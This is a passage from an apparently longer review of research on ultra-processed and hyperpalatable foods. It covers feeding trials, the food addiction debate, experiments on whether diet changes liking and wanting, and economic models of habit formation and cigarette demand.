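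The words "selectively disseminated" in the title suggest a deliberate choice, which a comparison like this can't establish. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds bought food companies that already made processed cheese and crackers, which tend to meet these thresholds whoever owns them. A stronger test would compare each brand's recipes before and after the purchase with those of similar brands that stayed independent. Even a clear change in the recipes wouldn't establish the motive. The thresholds date from 2019, so nobody in 1988 could have been aiming at them, and a developer who only wanted better ratings from tasters might have added the same salt.

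*Ultraprocessed Foods and Obesity Risk*, a critical review, asks whether manufacturers add sugar, fat and salt to make people eat more or because customers demand them. These explanations can be hard to separate in a closed loop, because the company keeps whichever level of salt sells better, whatever the reason. By 2018, more than 57% of foods were hyperpalatable because of their fat and sodium, whether or not a tobacco company had once owned the brand. Fazzino and colleagues think the tobacco companies' foods had saturated the market by then, but the figure would be the same if all manufacturers had been responding to similar sales data.

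### What people ate in the NIH trials

The best evidence on intake comes from a trial by Kevin Hall, then at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and colleagues. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah et al., 2019), 20 adults lived in a hospital ward for four weeks. Each ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for the other two, in random order. The researchers served about twice as much food as each person needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they wanted. The meals offered on the two diets had about the same calories, sugar, fat, sodium and fibre.

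People ate about 508 kcal more a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one. Almost all of the extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake stayed the same.

The participants also rated the meals and their own appetite on 100-point scales. They didn't find the ultra-processed meals significantly more pleasant or familiar. Their ratings of hunger, fullness, satisfaction and capacity to eat, which the researchers adjusted for the calories eaten, didn't differ significantly either. Hall and colleagues took this as a sign that better taste did not explain the extra intake, but the small number of participants weakens that evidence. The pleasantness ratings differed by 4.8 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the data are compatible with no difference and with one of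 about ten points. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, a 2026 review, still lists palatability as a possible confounder because the two menus offered very different dishes, such as ravioli on one and baked cod on the other.

Hall's team suggested other possible explanations for the difference in calorie intake. People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, perhaps because the food was softer. The solid food in those meals also had about 85% more calories per gram. The researchers had matched the meals' overall energy density only by counting drinks, in which they had dissolved fibre supplements. The ultra-processed diet also had slightly less protein, so people may have eaten more of it to get the protein they needed, though the team calculated that this could explain at most half of the difference.

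Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, including Hall, reanalysed the meals from this trial in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (2025). Leaving out snacks and drinks, they found that people on the unprocessed diet ate 57% more food by weight, an extra 726 g a day. All 20 participants ate more, filling up on fruit and vegetables, which have few calories per gram.

Brunstrom and colleagues also looked at how evenly each meal's energy came from carbohydrate and fat. If $x$ is carbohydrate's share of the energy from those two nutrients, their index is

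$$1 - |2x - 1|$$

which is 1 for an even blend and 0 for a meal with only one of the two. People ate more calories when the blend was more even, and the ultra-processed lunches and dinners had more even blends. This fits Fazzino's idea that combinations matter, although the participants chose what to put on their forks, so the blend was partly a result of their choices.

Other trials have had mixed results. The nutrition scientist Marion Nestle (2024) reports that a Japanese trial found a difference of 813 kcal a day, which its researchers attributed to less chewing. The trial had only nine participants, and the diets differed a lot in fibre. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* describes a trial in which 43 men ate each diet at home for three weeks and their energy intake didn't differ significantly. But the researchers supplied either adequate or excess calories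 and had no objective measure of what the men ate. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* compared two diets that were both about 95% ultra-processed, one of which people ate more slowly. Eating rate affected their energy intake over two weeks, so people can eat more of some ultra-processed foods than of others.

Hall's next trial was an attempt to find out which property of the food was responsible. It had four diets with the same overall sodium, sugar, carbohydrate, fat, fibre and protein. Since the totals were equal, the diets with fewer hyperpalatable foods presumably had the same nutrients spread differently among the dishes. Hall described the results from the first half of the participants in an interview with Bonnie Liebman of the magazine *Nutrition Action*:

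| Diet | Calories per gram | Hyperpalatable foods | Interim result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | Low | Few | Comparison diet |
| Ultra-processed | High | Many | About 1,000 kcal a day more |
| Ultra-processed | High | Few | More, though perhaps less so |
| Ultra-processed | Low | Few | No overconsumption |

The participants in the last row ate plenty of dyes, emulsifiers and preservatives and still didn't overeat, so Hall doubts that additives matter much for calorie intake. Comparing the third and fourth rows suggests that energy density does matter. The effect of hyperpalatability is the difference between the second and third rows, and Hall was cautious about it. The trial also had no diet with many hyperpalatable foods and few calories per gram, so it can't show whether salty vegetables in butter, say, would have the same effect as crackers.

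The trial's registry entry, *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*, lists 66 participants and a completion date of August 2025. Hall left NIH that April, saying that political appointees had censored his work. The full results don't seem to have come out as of early December 2026.

### The comparison with cigarettes

Some researchers think that the way companies make these foods matters more than any list of nutrients. Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026), in *From Tobacco to Ultraprocessed Food*, an article in the *Milbank Quarterly*, argue that ultra-processed foods resemble cigarettes in five ways:

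1. Manufacturers adjust the dose of the rewarding ingredient, which is nicotine in one case and mainly refined carbohydrate and fat in the other.
2. They speed up its delivery by breaking down the structure of the plant.
3. They add flavours and textures that bring people back.
4. They make the product available everywhere.
5. They reassure worried customers with reformulated versions, such as light cigarettes and low-fat snacks.

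The authors call both products "highly engineered delivery systems" and want regulators to treat such foods as addictive substances.

The article reviews existing research. Of its points, the one about speed has the most direct support, from feeding trials showing that people eat more when they eat faster. But eating speed is only loosely comparable to the speed at which nicotine reaches the brain, which takes seconds. The last two parallels concern marketing and distribution, and would also hold for bottled water if its makers advertised it as healthy and sold it widely. The claim that companies designed these foods for overuse goes further than most known cases of product development support, because the companies in those cases aimed for liking or sales.

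### Whether food can be addictive

The case for food addiction begins with reports from some people that they crave certain foods, try repeatedly to cut down, lose control over how much they eat and continue although it harms them. These are among the signs by which psychiatrists recognize drug addiction. The symptoms tend to involve particular foods, usually ones that combine refined carbohydrate with fat. Researchers can measure the symptoms with Gearhardt's questionnaire, the Yale Food Addiction Scale. Lustig (2025) recounts in *The battle over “food addiction”* that sugar has produced bingeing, craving and signs of withdrawal in rats. He acknowledges his bias, since he believes that some substances in food are addictive and belongs to a group that wants the diagnosis officially recognized.

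Sceptics accept that some people eat compulsively but doubt that a substance in the food is the cause. NeuroFAST, a group of European researchers, found no evidence in humans that any food, ingredient or additive other than caffeine causes a substance-based addiction. Its members prefer the term "eating addiction", which places the problem in the behaviour. Smokers depend on a single molecule, nicotine, and nobody has found an equivalent in cookies. The symptoms attributed to food addiction also overlap with those of binge eating disorder, an established psychiatric diagnosis whose usual treatment doesn't forbid any particular food.

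Critics have also pointed to the lack of solid evidence for withdrawal and tolerance. Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026), in *Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra‐Processed Food Policy*, reply that neither is necessary. Experts classed cocaine and nicotine as merely "habituating" for decades because they didn't fit a picture of addiction based on opioids, and the US Surgeon General's 1988 report on nicotine didn't require marked withdrawal or tolerance. They add that Hall's 2019 trial can't settle the matter, because it didn't select people with addictive eating. (Gearhardt has advised law firms on ultra-processed food, some of it for pay.)

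This is a good answer to the claim that food addiction is impossible by definition, but it doesn't show that the food causes the addiction. Psychiatrists' current manual recognizes gambling as an addiction even though it involves no withdrawal from a chemical, but gambling is a behaviour, which is roughly what the sceptics say about eating. To test whether the food is the cause, researchers would need to give people with these symptoms versions of the same food that differ in one property at a time, without telling them which version is which. If compulsive eating changed with the property, that would weaken the sceptics' case.

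The choice between the terms "food addiction" and "eating addiction" doesn't decide who is to blame, though Lustig writes that it does, with the industry at fault if the food is addictive and the consumer at fault if the eating is. Casinos can design slot machines around compulsive gamblers even though the machines contain no drug, and a food company could design snacks around compulsive eaters.

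Caffeine is the only ingredient that both sides agree can cause dependence, and a company could miss that effect at the design stage. Soft drink makers describe caffeine as a flavouring, but Lustig cites a blind test in which only 8% of frequent cola drinkers could detect it. A taste panel would therefore probably score a cola the same with or without it.

### Pleasure or intake

The name "hyperpalatable" implies that people overeat these foods because they taste so good. In *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* (2026), David Ludwig, an endocrinologist at Boston Children's Hospital, argues that this reasoning is circular. He says researchers define hyperpalatable foods by nutrient combinations linked to overconsumption, then explain the overconsumption by saying that the foods are hyperpalatable. Neither step requires measuring how much people enjoy the foods. Ludwig is criticizing Nova's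 supporters and a recent lawsuit, and he doesn't discuss the 2019 definition.

The objection applies only partly to Fazzino and colleagues' 2019 definition. Its thresholds are fixed numbers, so researchers can apply them to new foods and test whether people eat more of them, as Hall's four-diet trial did. But the thresholds are based on a list of 75 foods that came partly from research on food addiction, including the Yale scale, so the list reflected which foods people have trouble with as well as which they enjoy. Ludwig remarks that many foods people binge on, such as bread and popcorn, are fairly bland, but the thresholds count both as hyperpalatable if they are salty enough.

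The problem extends beyond this definition. Oosterlinck and Segers write that people eat more as palatability rises, but they also list the amount eaten as one way researchers measure palatability. If a study uses that measure, people eat more of palatable food by definition.

Ludwig's own explanation is that processing makes carbohydrate digest too quickly. In a blinded experiment, he and his colleagues gave men two meals with the same calories, nutrients and sweetness, one of which digested faster. Four hours after the faster meal, blood sugar was lower, hunger was greater, and a brain region involved in craving was more active. This would make people eat more later even if they hadn't enjoyed the meal more. *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge* (Dolan, 2026) describes a newer trial in *Nature Metabolism* that partly fits this explanation.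 An ultra-processed meal raised insulin substantially more than a whole-food meal with nearly identical nutrients. But neither result shows how much people eat over days or weeks, and Hall's participants ate more during breakfast, lunch and dinner, when eating speed and energy density could act directly.

In *Nutritional Intelligence?* (Kanyamibwa, Chédeville and colleagues, 2026), 62 Finnish adults rated photographs of 72 familiar snacks, 28 of which met the 2019 definition of hyperpalatable food. They liked the 44 snacks that didn't meet it about 3 points more on a 100-point scale. They also expected those 44 to be more filling, thought them healthier, and said they ate them about one day a month more often.

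The study's conclusion that people prefer snacks that aren't hyperpalatable is a generous reading of a 3-point difference in ratings. That difference comes from a model that holds constant whether a snack's calories come from carbohydrate, fat or both. People liked snacks with both considerably more, and most of the hyperpalatable snacks were of that type, so the model removes one thing that might make them appealing. Without this adjustment, the two groups of snacks had practically the same average ratings. The participants were young, healthy and well educated, and they looked at pictures without eating anything. The study also didn't measure wanting. It is decent evidence that passing the thresholds doesn't make a familiar snack much better liked, at least in Finland. The question is still open, because *Hyper-palatable foods in elementary school lunches* cites evidence that healthy people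 do prefer and choose hyperpalatable foods.

People ate more on ultra-processed diets with many calories per gram, at least over a week or two in a hospital ward. In the 2019 trial, they did so without rating the meals as clearly better. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal with each day of that trial, so the difference in intake might shrink over a longer period. How much hyperpalatability adds to the extra intake is still uncertain.

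A company that scores its recipes by sales will favor the one that sells more, whatever the reason. Suppose it sells two versions of a cracker at the same price, and one dissolves so quickly that people take another handful before they feel full. Buyers of that version finish the packet and buy the next one sooner, so it scores higher even if tasters enjoy both equally.

But higher intake doesn't always mean higher sales. The ingredients of Hall's ultra-processed meals cost $106 a week for 2,000 kcal a day, and those of the unprocessed meals cost $151. His participants ate roughly 3,000 and 2,500 kcal a day, so at those prices they would have spent about $160 a week on the ultra-processed diet and $190 on the unprocessed one. Higher intake most reliably means higher sales when two versions of the same product sell at the same price, as when a company tests a new recipe against the old one.

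## Whether eating a product changes later liking and wanting

The NIH trials measured how much people ate while on each diet. They don't show whether two weeks of ultra-processed meals changed what people wanted to eat afterwards, which would take a different kind of experiment to find out.

Suppose the canned-coffee company wants to know whether recipe B changes the people who drink it. Comparing B's regular drinkers with A's won't tell it much, because they chose their own coffee and their tastes may have differed all along. So the company recruits volunteers and gives half of them A and half of them B, at random. Everyone rates how much they like and want the same set of test cans, once at the start and again after eight weeks. If $W$ is a group's average wanting for one of the test cans, the effect of drinking B instead of A is

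$$(W_B^{\text{after}} - W_B^{\text{before}}) - (W_A^{\text{after}} - W_A^{\text{before}})$$

Suppose wanting rises from 50 to 58 points among people drinking B and from 50 to 55 among those drinking A. Drinking B rather than A therefore raises wanting by 3 points. The 5 points that both groups gained could come from colder weather, practice with the test, or something both recipes do, such as delivering caffeine. The experiment can't separate these causes because it only compares B with A.

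Giving each group the same test cans matters as much as assigning people at random. If each group rated only its own recipe, a higher score for B might just mean that B is the better coffee.

In *Salt taste perceptions and preferences are unrelated to sodium*, 48 adults rated chicken broths with different amounts of salt. The study found no relation between their preferences and the sodium in their diet records. In most experiments that changed people's salt intake, however, their preferences changed too. The broth study didn't randomly assign people to diets, so lasting differences between them could have hidden an effect that appears when the same person changes diet.

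### Two yoghurts a day

Rats and mice that live on high-fat food lose interest in their ordinary chow, sometimes within a day. Edwin Thanarajah, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues (2023), in *Habitual daily intake of a sweet and fatty snack modulates reward*, looked for a similar effect in people. For eight weeks, 49 adults of normal weight ate two small pots of yoghurt a day on top of their usual diet. They were randomly assigned one of two yoghurts and didn't know which they had. One got 41% of its calories from fat and 46% from carbohydrate, while the other had less of both and much more protein. Each pot had just under 80 kcal.

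By these figures, one group ate only about 4 g more fat and 7 g more carbohydrate a day than the other, and 15 g less protein. The groups didn't differ in weight gain or in markers such as insulin resistance. If the yoghurt changed anyone's preferences, it did so with a small difference in diet.

Before and after the eight weeks, everyone tasted four puddings (0% to 15.6% fat) and four apple juices with different amounts of added sugar, and rated how much they wanted and liked each one. Afterwards, people who had eaten the high-fat yoghurt wanted the fat-free pudding less than the other group did (p = 0.0004).

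The statistical evidence for this is weaker than that number suggests. Researchers usually first test whether the diets had different effects across all four puddings. For wanting, the paper reports p = 0.039 for this overall test, below the customary limit of 0.05, but the statistic printed next to it, F(3,135) = 2.56, corresponds to a p of about 0.06. For liking, the overall test was not significant (p = 0.31). The team had predicted that liking for the fat-free pudding would fall, so they tested it separately and found that it had (p = 0.015).

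The high-fat group also wanted the fattiest pudding less (p = 0.02), the opposite of what we would expect if they had simply developed a taste for fat. Their preference may have shifted towards puddings with a medium fat content, or one of these results may be due to chance.

Both groups came to want the juices with little or no added sugar less than before. Because this happened in both groups, the sweeter yoghurt may not be the cause. The cause could be anything both groups went through, including tasting the same juices again.

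If the result for the fat-free pudding is real, it could help the maker of a rich yoghurt without making anyone want that yoghurt more, because its customers would lose interest in the lighter alternatives. Preference discovery is an unlikely explanation, since the team only admitted people who already liked the yoghurt.

Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains. A coloured shape signalled whether a sip of milkshake or tasteless liquid was coming. After eight weeks of the high-fat yoghurt, the milkshake signal produced more activity in several regions, including the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine cells. Drinking the milkshake produced more activity in the insula, which processes taste and signals from the body. In a task without food, people heard a tone and guessed whether a face or a house would appear, while the odds kept changing. After the eight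 weeks, the high-fat group's brain activity followed the errors in their guesses more closely, and the team concluded that the snack affected learning in general.

The stronger response to a cue resembles the first stage of Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, but activity in the midbrain isn't the same as wanting a milkshake. The statistical test was also lenient. According to the notes to the results, it could pick out a region where activity rose on average across both groups, even if it rose no more in the high-fat group. The team then checked each group separately and found increases only after the high-fat yoghurt, which is weaker evidence than directly comparing the two increases. In the guessing task, they had to drop so many people for slow or poor performance that only 18 were left in each group at the end.

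The experiment didn't measure whether anyone went on to eat or buy more.

### Six months of more or less sweetness

The World Health Organization and other agencies advise people to eat a less sweet diet, partly on the theory that eating sweet food strengthens the taste for it. Čad, Mars and colleagues (2026) tested this theory in *The Sweet Tooth Trial* by supplying 180 Dutch adults with about half of their daily food for six months. The share of supplied products that tasted sweet was 7% in the low-sweetness group, 35% in the regular group and 80% in the high-sweetness group. The sweetness came from sugar, low-calorie sweeteners, fruit and dairy products, and the team designed the three diets to have similar calories and nutrients. They told participants that the study was about the colour, taste and texture of food, and only 17 guessed its real purpose.

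The test foods were lemonade, custard and cake, each in a familiar and an unfamiliar flavour (plain and tamarind for the cake) at five levels of sweetness. After six months, the groups had not diverged in their ratings (p = 0.56), their weight, or the amount of sweet food they chose at a free breakfast. The share of breakfast calories from sweet food fell from about 37% to 31% in all three groups, so someone who studied only the low-sweetness group might have attributed the fall to its diet.

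When the free food stopped, people went back to getting about 20% of their calories from sweet food, although local supermarkets sold everything they had been eating. Čad and colleagues take this as a sign that adults seek a certain balance of sweetness, but people may instead have returned to their old shopping habits. Either way, half a year of free sweet snacks didn't turn them into lasting customers.

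The trial's main weakness is that the diets differed less than planned. The high-sweetness group was supposed to get 40–45% of its calories from sweet food but got 27%, only about 4 percentage points more than at the start. The low-sweetness group got 14%, a decrease of about 6 points. This makes the trial a reasonable test of eating somewhat less sweet food but a poor test of eating a lot more. The team chose the number of participants to detect changes of roughly 10%, so the trial could have missed smaller ones.

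Some of the study's funding came from companies and trade groups with an interest in sweetness, such as Unilever, the American Beverage Association and the International Sweeteners Association. These funders could advise the researchers, but only an independent committee of scientists could give binding advice. The researchers also registered their plan and did the first analysis without knowing which participants were in which group, so the funders would have had trouble influencing the result.

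Earlier trials mostly agree with this one. Čad and colleagues describe two others, lasting three and six months, in which people consumed less sugar or less sweet soft drinks and their liking for sweetness didn't change. They know of two trials that suggested a change, but only for sweet liquids much like the drinks people had been having. They give these trials less weight because their own question was whether liking for sweetness changes in general. The narrower change might matter more to a soft-drink company, which only needs customers to come to like drinks similar to its own.

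### Salt

Preferences have followed diet more clearly with salt. In *Long-term reduction in dietary sodium alters the taste of salt* (1982), young adults kept to a low-sodium diet for five months. The amount of salt they found most pleasant in soup and crackers fell, but it did not fall in a comparison group that ate as usual.

In *Effect of dietary sodium restriction on taste responses to sodium chloride* (1986), a year-long randomized trial, people salted a cream soup to their own taste. Those on a low-sodium diet went from 0.72% salt at the start to 0.33% by week 24. They also rated very salty soup lower than before and mildly salted soup higher. The adjustment took about three months, since they added similar amounts of salt in weeks 13, 24 and 52.

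The bliss point for salt had fallen by more than half. A soup company that ran its taste panel in the first week would have made its soup about twice as salty as one that tested the same people six months later. A company that tried a low-salt soup for only a month might drop it before its customers adjusted. But these people had cut down on salt in their whole diet, and one low-salt soup among salty meals may not change anyone's preferences.

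By contrast, a smaller experiment found that eating less sodium didn't change people's taste for salt. In *Failure to compensate decreased dietary sodium with increased table salt usage* (1987), eleven students ate all their meals at a research centre, where the staff cut the sodium in the food by about half for ten weeks. The students could use a salt shaker, but replaced less than 20% of the missing sodium with it.

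Eleven people may be too few to reveal a change. Salt from a shaker also stays on the surface, so the food may have tasted saltier than its sodium content suggests. A third possible explanation would weaken the evidence from the other two experiments. The students didn't know the researchers were tracking the shaker, whereas the people in the 1982 experiment managed their own low-sodium diets and knew they were meant to avoid salt, so some of them may have rated the soup accordingly. However, Čad and colleagues cite another experiment from the 1980s in which adding salt to the diet altered preferences, so the effect may not be limited to people who are trying to cut down.

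### Whole diets and younger people

In Greenland, imported food has displaced much of the traditional diet of fish, seal and caribou. Pedersen, Beaulieu and colleagues (2022), in *Food Reward after a Traditional Inuit or a Westernised Diet*, studied 44 adults there who had spent four weeks on a randomly assigned diet, either traditional or Westernised. To measure liking, they showed participants pictures of 16 foods and asked how pleasant each would be to taste. To measure wanting, they had participants make 96 choices between two pictures, each as fast as possible, and scored both the choices and the speed.

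The groups differed in only one of twelve comparisons, which could easily be chance. Contrary to expectation, people who had eaten the traditional diet wanted sweet, fatty foods more, perhaps because they missed what they had given up. The researchers had no ratings from before the diets, and everyone had just drunk a glucose solution, which probably made sweet foods less appealing.

*The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) describes a trial in 27 people aged 18 to 25. For two weeks they got 81% of their calories from ultra-processed food, and for another two weeks they got none from it, with a four-week break in between. Partly to prevent the overeating that occurred in the NIH trials, the researchers gave people only the calories they needed to maintain their weight. According to Virginia Tech's *All you can eat* (2025), they also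 matched the two diets on 22 characteristics, including fibre, added sugar and energy density.

After each diet, participants came in hungry and got a breakfast tray with about 1,800 kcal of food, some of it ultra-processed. They had 30 minutes to eat as much as they liked. On average, they ate the same amount after both diets and chose the same proportion of ultra-processed food.

The 18- to 21-year-olds ate more after the ultra-processed diet, while those aged 22 to 25 didn't. According to Virginia Tech, the younger group was also more likely to keep eating when snacks followed the breakfast. These findings come from an exploratory analysis of a small sample. *The Influence of Ultra-Processed Foods Consumption on the Eating Behaviors of Adolescents* (2025), a dissertation on the same trial, reports no overall effect of diet on eating without hunger, but it does report that the order of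 the diets influenced how much people ate at the buffet. Everyone tried both diets, so if the ultra-processed diet had a lasting effect, people who ate it first would carry that effect into their second diet, and the two diets would look more alike than they are.

Brain scans from this trial don't clearly match the results of the yoghurt experiment. *The Impact of Controlled Diets High-In and Free of Ultra Processed Foods* (2026), a second dissertation, found that in the younger group a milkshake produced less activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in judging how rewarding something is, after the ultra-processed diet, and more after the diet without ultra-processed food. The yoghurt experiment found increases, though in different regions. The younger people also ate more at breakfast after the ultra-processed diet, despite the reduced brain response, so a scan is a poor substitute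 for observing what people eat. The dissertation also found that people did better on a test of self-control after the diet without ultra-processed food. A product could conceivably raise its sales by weakening buyers' self-control, without changing liking or wanting.

All the participants in these experiments were adults. In *Ultra-Processed Foods in Early Life*, Temneanu, Bozomitu and colleagues (2026) point out that an exposure may affect a two-year-old much more than a forty-year-old, because the systems that regulate appetite are still developing at two. They also say that trials in children are scarce and that most evidence on mechanisms comes from animals or adults. This gap matters because American schoolchildren get about 59% of their calories from ultra-processed food.

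The other evidence on children is indirect. Čad and colleagues mention a study that linked sugar rationing in the first 1,000 days of life to less diabetes and heart disease almost six decades later. The study's researchers suggested that rationing had given people a lifelong weaker taste for sweetness, but health outcomes don't measure liking. Another study found no link between how much sweet food infants ate and how much they liked sweetness in their first year. Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues cite a study that followed adolescents for four years. Those who ate more fat liked a rich milkshake more and a light one less, but they had chosen their own diets, so their existing tastes may have led them to eat more fat.

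### Why the results might differ

| What differed between diets | People | Length | Liking | Wanting or free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat and sugar against protein, in yoghurt | 49 adults | 8 weeks | Lower for fat-free pudding, in a planned test | Lower for the leanest and fattiest puddings |
| Sweetness, with similar nutrients | 180 adults | 6 months | No change | No difference at breakfast |
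| Salt (1982) | Young adults | 5 months | Shifted to less salt | Not reported |
| Salt (1986) | Adults | 1 year | Shifted to less salt | Added less salt to soup |
| Salt (1987) | 11 students | 10 weeks | No change | Replaced little of the missing salt |
| Traditional or Westernised food | 44 adults | 4 weeks | No difference | Higher for sweet, fatty food after the traditional diet |
| Ultra-processed food, with similar nutrients | 27 people aged 18–25 | 2 weeks per diet | Not reported for the test meal | No overall difference at breakfast |

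People may learn to prefer a food because of its effects after they swallow it. The gut detects fat and sugar and signals the brain, and in animals these signals affect dopamine and later food choices. This would explain why the yoghurt had an effect and sweetness didn't, since the three sweetness diets had similar nutrients. It can't be the whole explanation, because salt has no calories and people's preferences still changed with the amount in their diet. Researchers could test the idea with four yoghurts, a sweet and a plain version of both a high-fat and a high-protein yoghurt. None of these experiments separated taste from nutrients in this way.

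The size of the change in diet might also matter. The sweetness groups moved only a few percentage points from where they started, while people on low-sodium diets probably made a much bigger change. But the two yoghurts differed by only a few grams of fat, so size alone doesn't explain the results.

The studies also differed in how closely the test foods resembled what people had been eating. Pudding and milkshake are a lot like yoghurt, while the sweetness trial averaged its ratings over six foods, half of them in unfamiliar flavours. If eating a product mainly changes the taste for similar products, the yoghurt experiment was well suited to detecting the change and the sweetness trial wasn't. Testing this would require both similar and dissimilar test foods after the same exposure.

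A trial that mostly measures liking could also miss a change in wanting. In the sweetness trial, the results from the free breakfast and the return to old eating patterns are evidence against a missed change, because people who had come to want sweet food more should have chosen more of it. In the yoghurt experiment, people answered direct questions about wanting, but they did so with the pudding already in their mouths, when wanting and liking are hard to tell apart. To measure the urge that Robinson and Berridge describe, researchers could show people a picture of the food before they taste any, and measure how hard they will work for it or how much they will pay.

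The effect of the yoghurt may also not be real, since the evidence comes from 49 people and an overall test close to the threshold for statistical significance. Repeating the experiment with several hundred people would show whether it is.

Little is known about how long any change lasts. The sweetness trial followed people for four months after the free food ended, but the yoghurt experiment did not follow participants after their last pot. If they wanted fat-free pudding again a month later, a company would benefit from the change only while its customers kept eating the yoghurt.

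## Habit formation in economic models and purchase records

Economists have a simple way to describe an effect of consumption that builds up and wears off. They combine a person's past consumption into a single number, the *habit stock*, which fades with time:

$$S_{t+1} = (1-\delta)S_t + q_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the stock at the start of month $t$, $q_t$ is the amount consumed that month, and $\delta$ is the fraction of the stock that fades each month. Suppose someone drinks 20 cans of coffee a month and her stock fades by a fifth each month ($\delta = 0.2$). The stock levels off at 100, where the 20 units lost each month equal the 20 gained. If she stops drinking coffee, the stock falls to 80 after one month, 64 after two, and about half its original level after three.

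The stock matters only if it affects demand. In the simplest version,

$$q_t = a + bS_t$$

where $a$ depends on price and income. If $b$ is positive, past consumption raises present demand, which is habit. If $b$ is negative, past consumption lowers it, which is satiation: someone who has just bought three staplers won't want another for a while. With $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, a new coffee drinker has 10 cans in her first month, 11 in her second and 11.9 in her third, and approaches 20. With $b = -0.1$ she also starts at 10 but drops towards 6.7.

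Habit makes people respond to prices slowly. If a price rise cuts $a$ from 10 to 8, the established drinker goes from 20 cans to 18 in the first month. Drinking less then shrinks her stock, which reduces her demand further, until she settles at 16. The long-run effect is the immediate one divided by $1 - b/\delta$, so in this case it is twice as large. (If $b$ were as large as $\delta$, her consumption would never level off.)

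The equations don't specify why demand rises with the stock, so the acquirer, the dependent buyer and the routine buyer of canned coffee could all have the same $b$.

### What buyers know about their own habits

In the model from Robert Pollak's *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions* (1970), buyers choose what suits them best each month, given the habits they already have, and don't foresee the habits they are forming. Past consumption acts like a minimum requirement, so to someone used to 20 cans, 15 may feel like too few. In *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* (1976), Pollak showed that a certain condition must hold before the consumption levels people eventually settle into can be treated as the choices of someone with one fixed set of preferences.

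In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy assumed much more foresight and built on Stigler and Becker's argument that tastes are stable. A person's utility is $u(c, S, y)$, where $c$ is consumption of the addictive good, $S$ is the habit stock and $y$ is everything else. The function $u$ never changes, and an addict differs from a beginner only in having a larger $S$. This stability is partly a matter of definition. If a larger stock makes someone choose cigarettes over chocolate at prices where they used to choose chocolate, what they would choose has changed, whether or not we call their tastes stable.

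In Becker and Murphy's model, addictive goods have two properties. The more people have consumed, the more they want (reinforcement) and the less they enjoy any given amount (tolerance). Buyers know this and smoke only if the pleasure outweighs both the price of the cigarette and the harm of future addiction, so a person can become addicted without making a mistake.

The third account keeps the foresight but drops the self-control. Gruber and Kőszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, assume that people value the present and future as

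$$U_t + \beta\left(d\,U_{t+1} + d^2\,U_{t+2} + \dots\right)$$

where $d$ is an ordinary discount for delay and $\beta$, which is less than 1, reduces the weight of everything that isn't happening now. Take $\beta = 0.6$ and, for simplicity, $d = 1$. A cigarette gives 5 units of pleasure and does 7 units of harm later. For a cigarette tomorrow, both numbers shrink to 60%, so the smoker compares 3 with 4.2 and plans to abstain. When tomorrow comes, the pleasure counts in full, 5 is more than 4.2, and she smokes.

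Only some people with such preferences know they have them. Those who know may pay to restrict their own choices, for example by betting friends that they will quit smoking. In one experiment, people tore up a dollar bill for each cigarette they smoked above their daily limit. The smokers in Becker and Murphy's model would have no reason to restrict their choices, because they already follow their own plans.

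Those who don't know will predict their own behavior badly. Gruber and Kőszegi cite a survey in which 56% of high school seniors who smoked said they wouldn't be smoking in five years, but only 31% of them had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who had expected to quit were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who had not expected to quit. Failed attempts to quit are weaker evidence, because smokers might try repeatedly if they are unsure how hard quitting is, although Gruber and Kőszegi doubt that anyone learns this so slowly.

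### When a cigarette tax is announced

Suppose a state announces in November that it will raise its cigarette tax in January. In Pollak's model, smokers smoke as before until January. In Becker and Murphy's model, they cut down in November because they expect to smoke less after the tax rises, so they have less reason to build up a large habit stock, which mainly makes later cigarettes more enjoyable. Smokers in Gruber and Kőszegi's model also cut down early because they look ahead, even if they don't stick to their plans.

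Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy tested whether smokers look ahead in 1994, using cigarette sales in American states from 1955 to 1985. Sales were lower in years before a price rise, which seemed to confirm that they do. Gruber and Kőszegi found several problems with the test. States enacted only 8 of the 160 tax increases between 1973 and 1996 as much as a year ahead, so smokers could hardly have known the next year's prices. Prices may also have risen over the years in states where smoking was declining, in which case next year's price would predict this year's sales even if no smoker looked ahead. When Gruber and Kőszegi allowed for a separate sales trend in each state, the result reversed.

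Their own test used the weeks or months between a cigarette tax becoming law and taking effect. They measured smoking with American birth records, which cover about 4 million births a year and since 1989 have listed how much the mother smokes. Smoking fell by about 1.8% for every 10% that the price was due to rise, roughly as much as it fell in response to a tax already in force. The result held when they allowed for state trends, and it is good evidence against Pollak's account of smokers, at least for women who have just been pregnant. These women may not be typical, and some may have under-reported their smoking, though under-reporting would matter only if it changed when a tax was announced.

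Cigarette sales, by contrast, rose before tax increases. In November 1988, California announced that its cigarette tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January. Sales went from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell to around 6, because smokers, and possibly some shops, were stocking up. The same thing happened in other states, so a company that looked only at its sales before a tax increase would have seen what looked like growing demand, even though the birth records suggest people were smoking less.

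Gruber and Kőszegi couldn't distinguish their account from Becker and Murphy's because the two predict nearly the same response to a tax. The long-run response to prices doesn't help much either. Kaestner and Callison (2018), in *An Assessment of the Forward-Looking Hypothesis of the Demand for Cigarettes*, describe a larger long-run response as a key prediction of rational addiction, but the coffee drinker above also responds more in the long run, without looking ahead.

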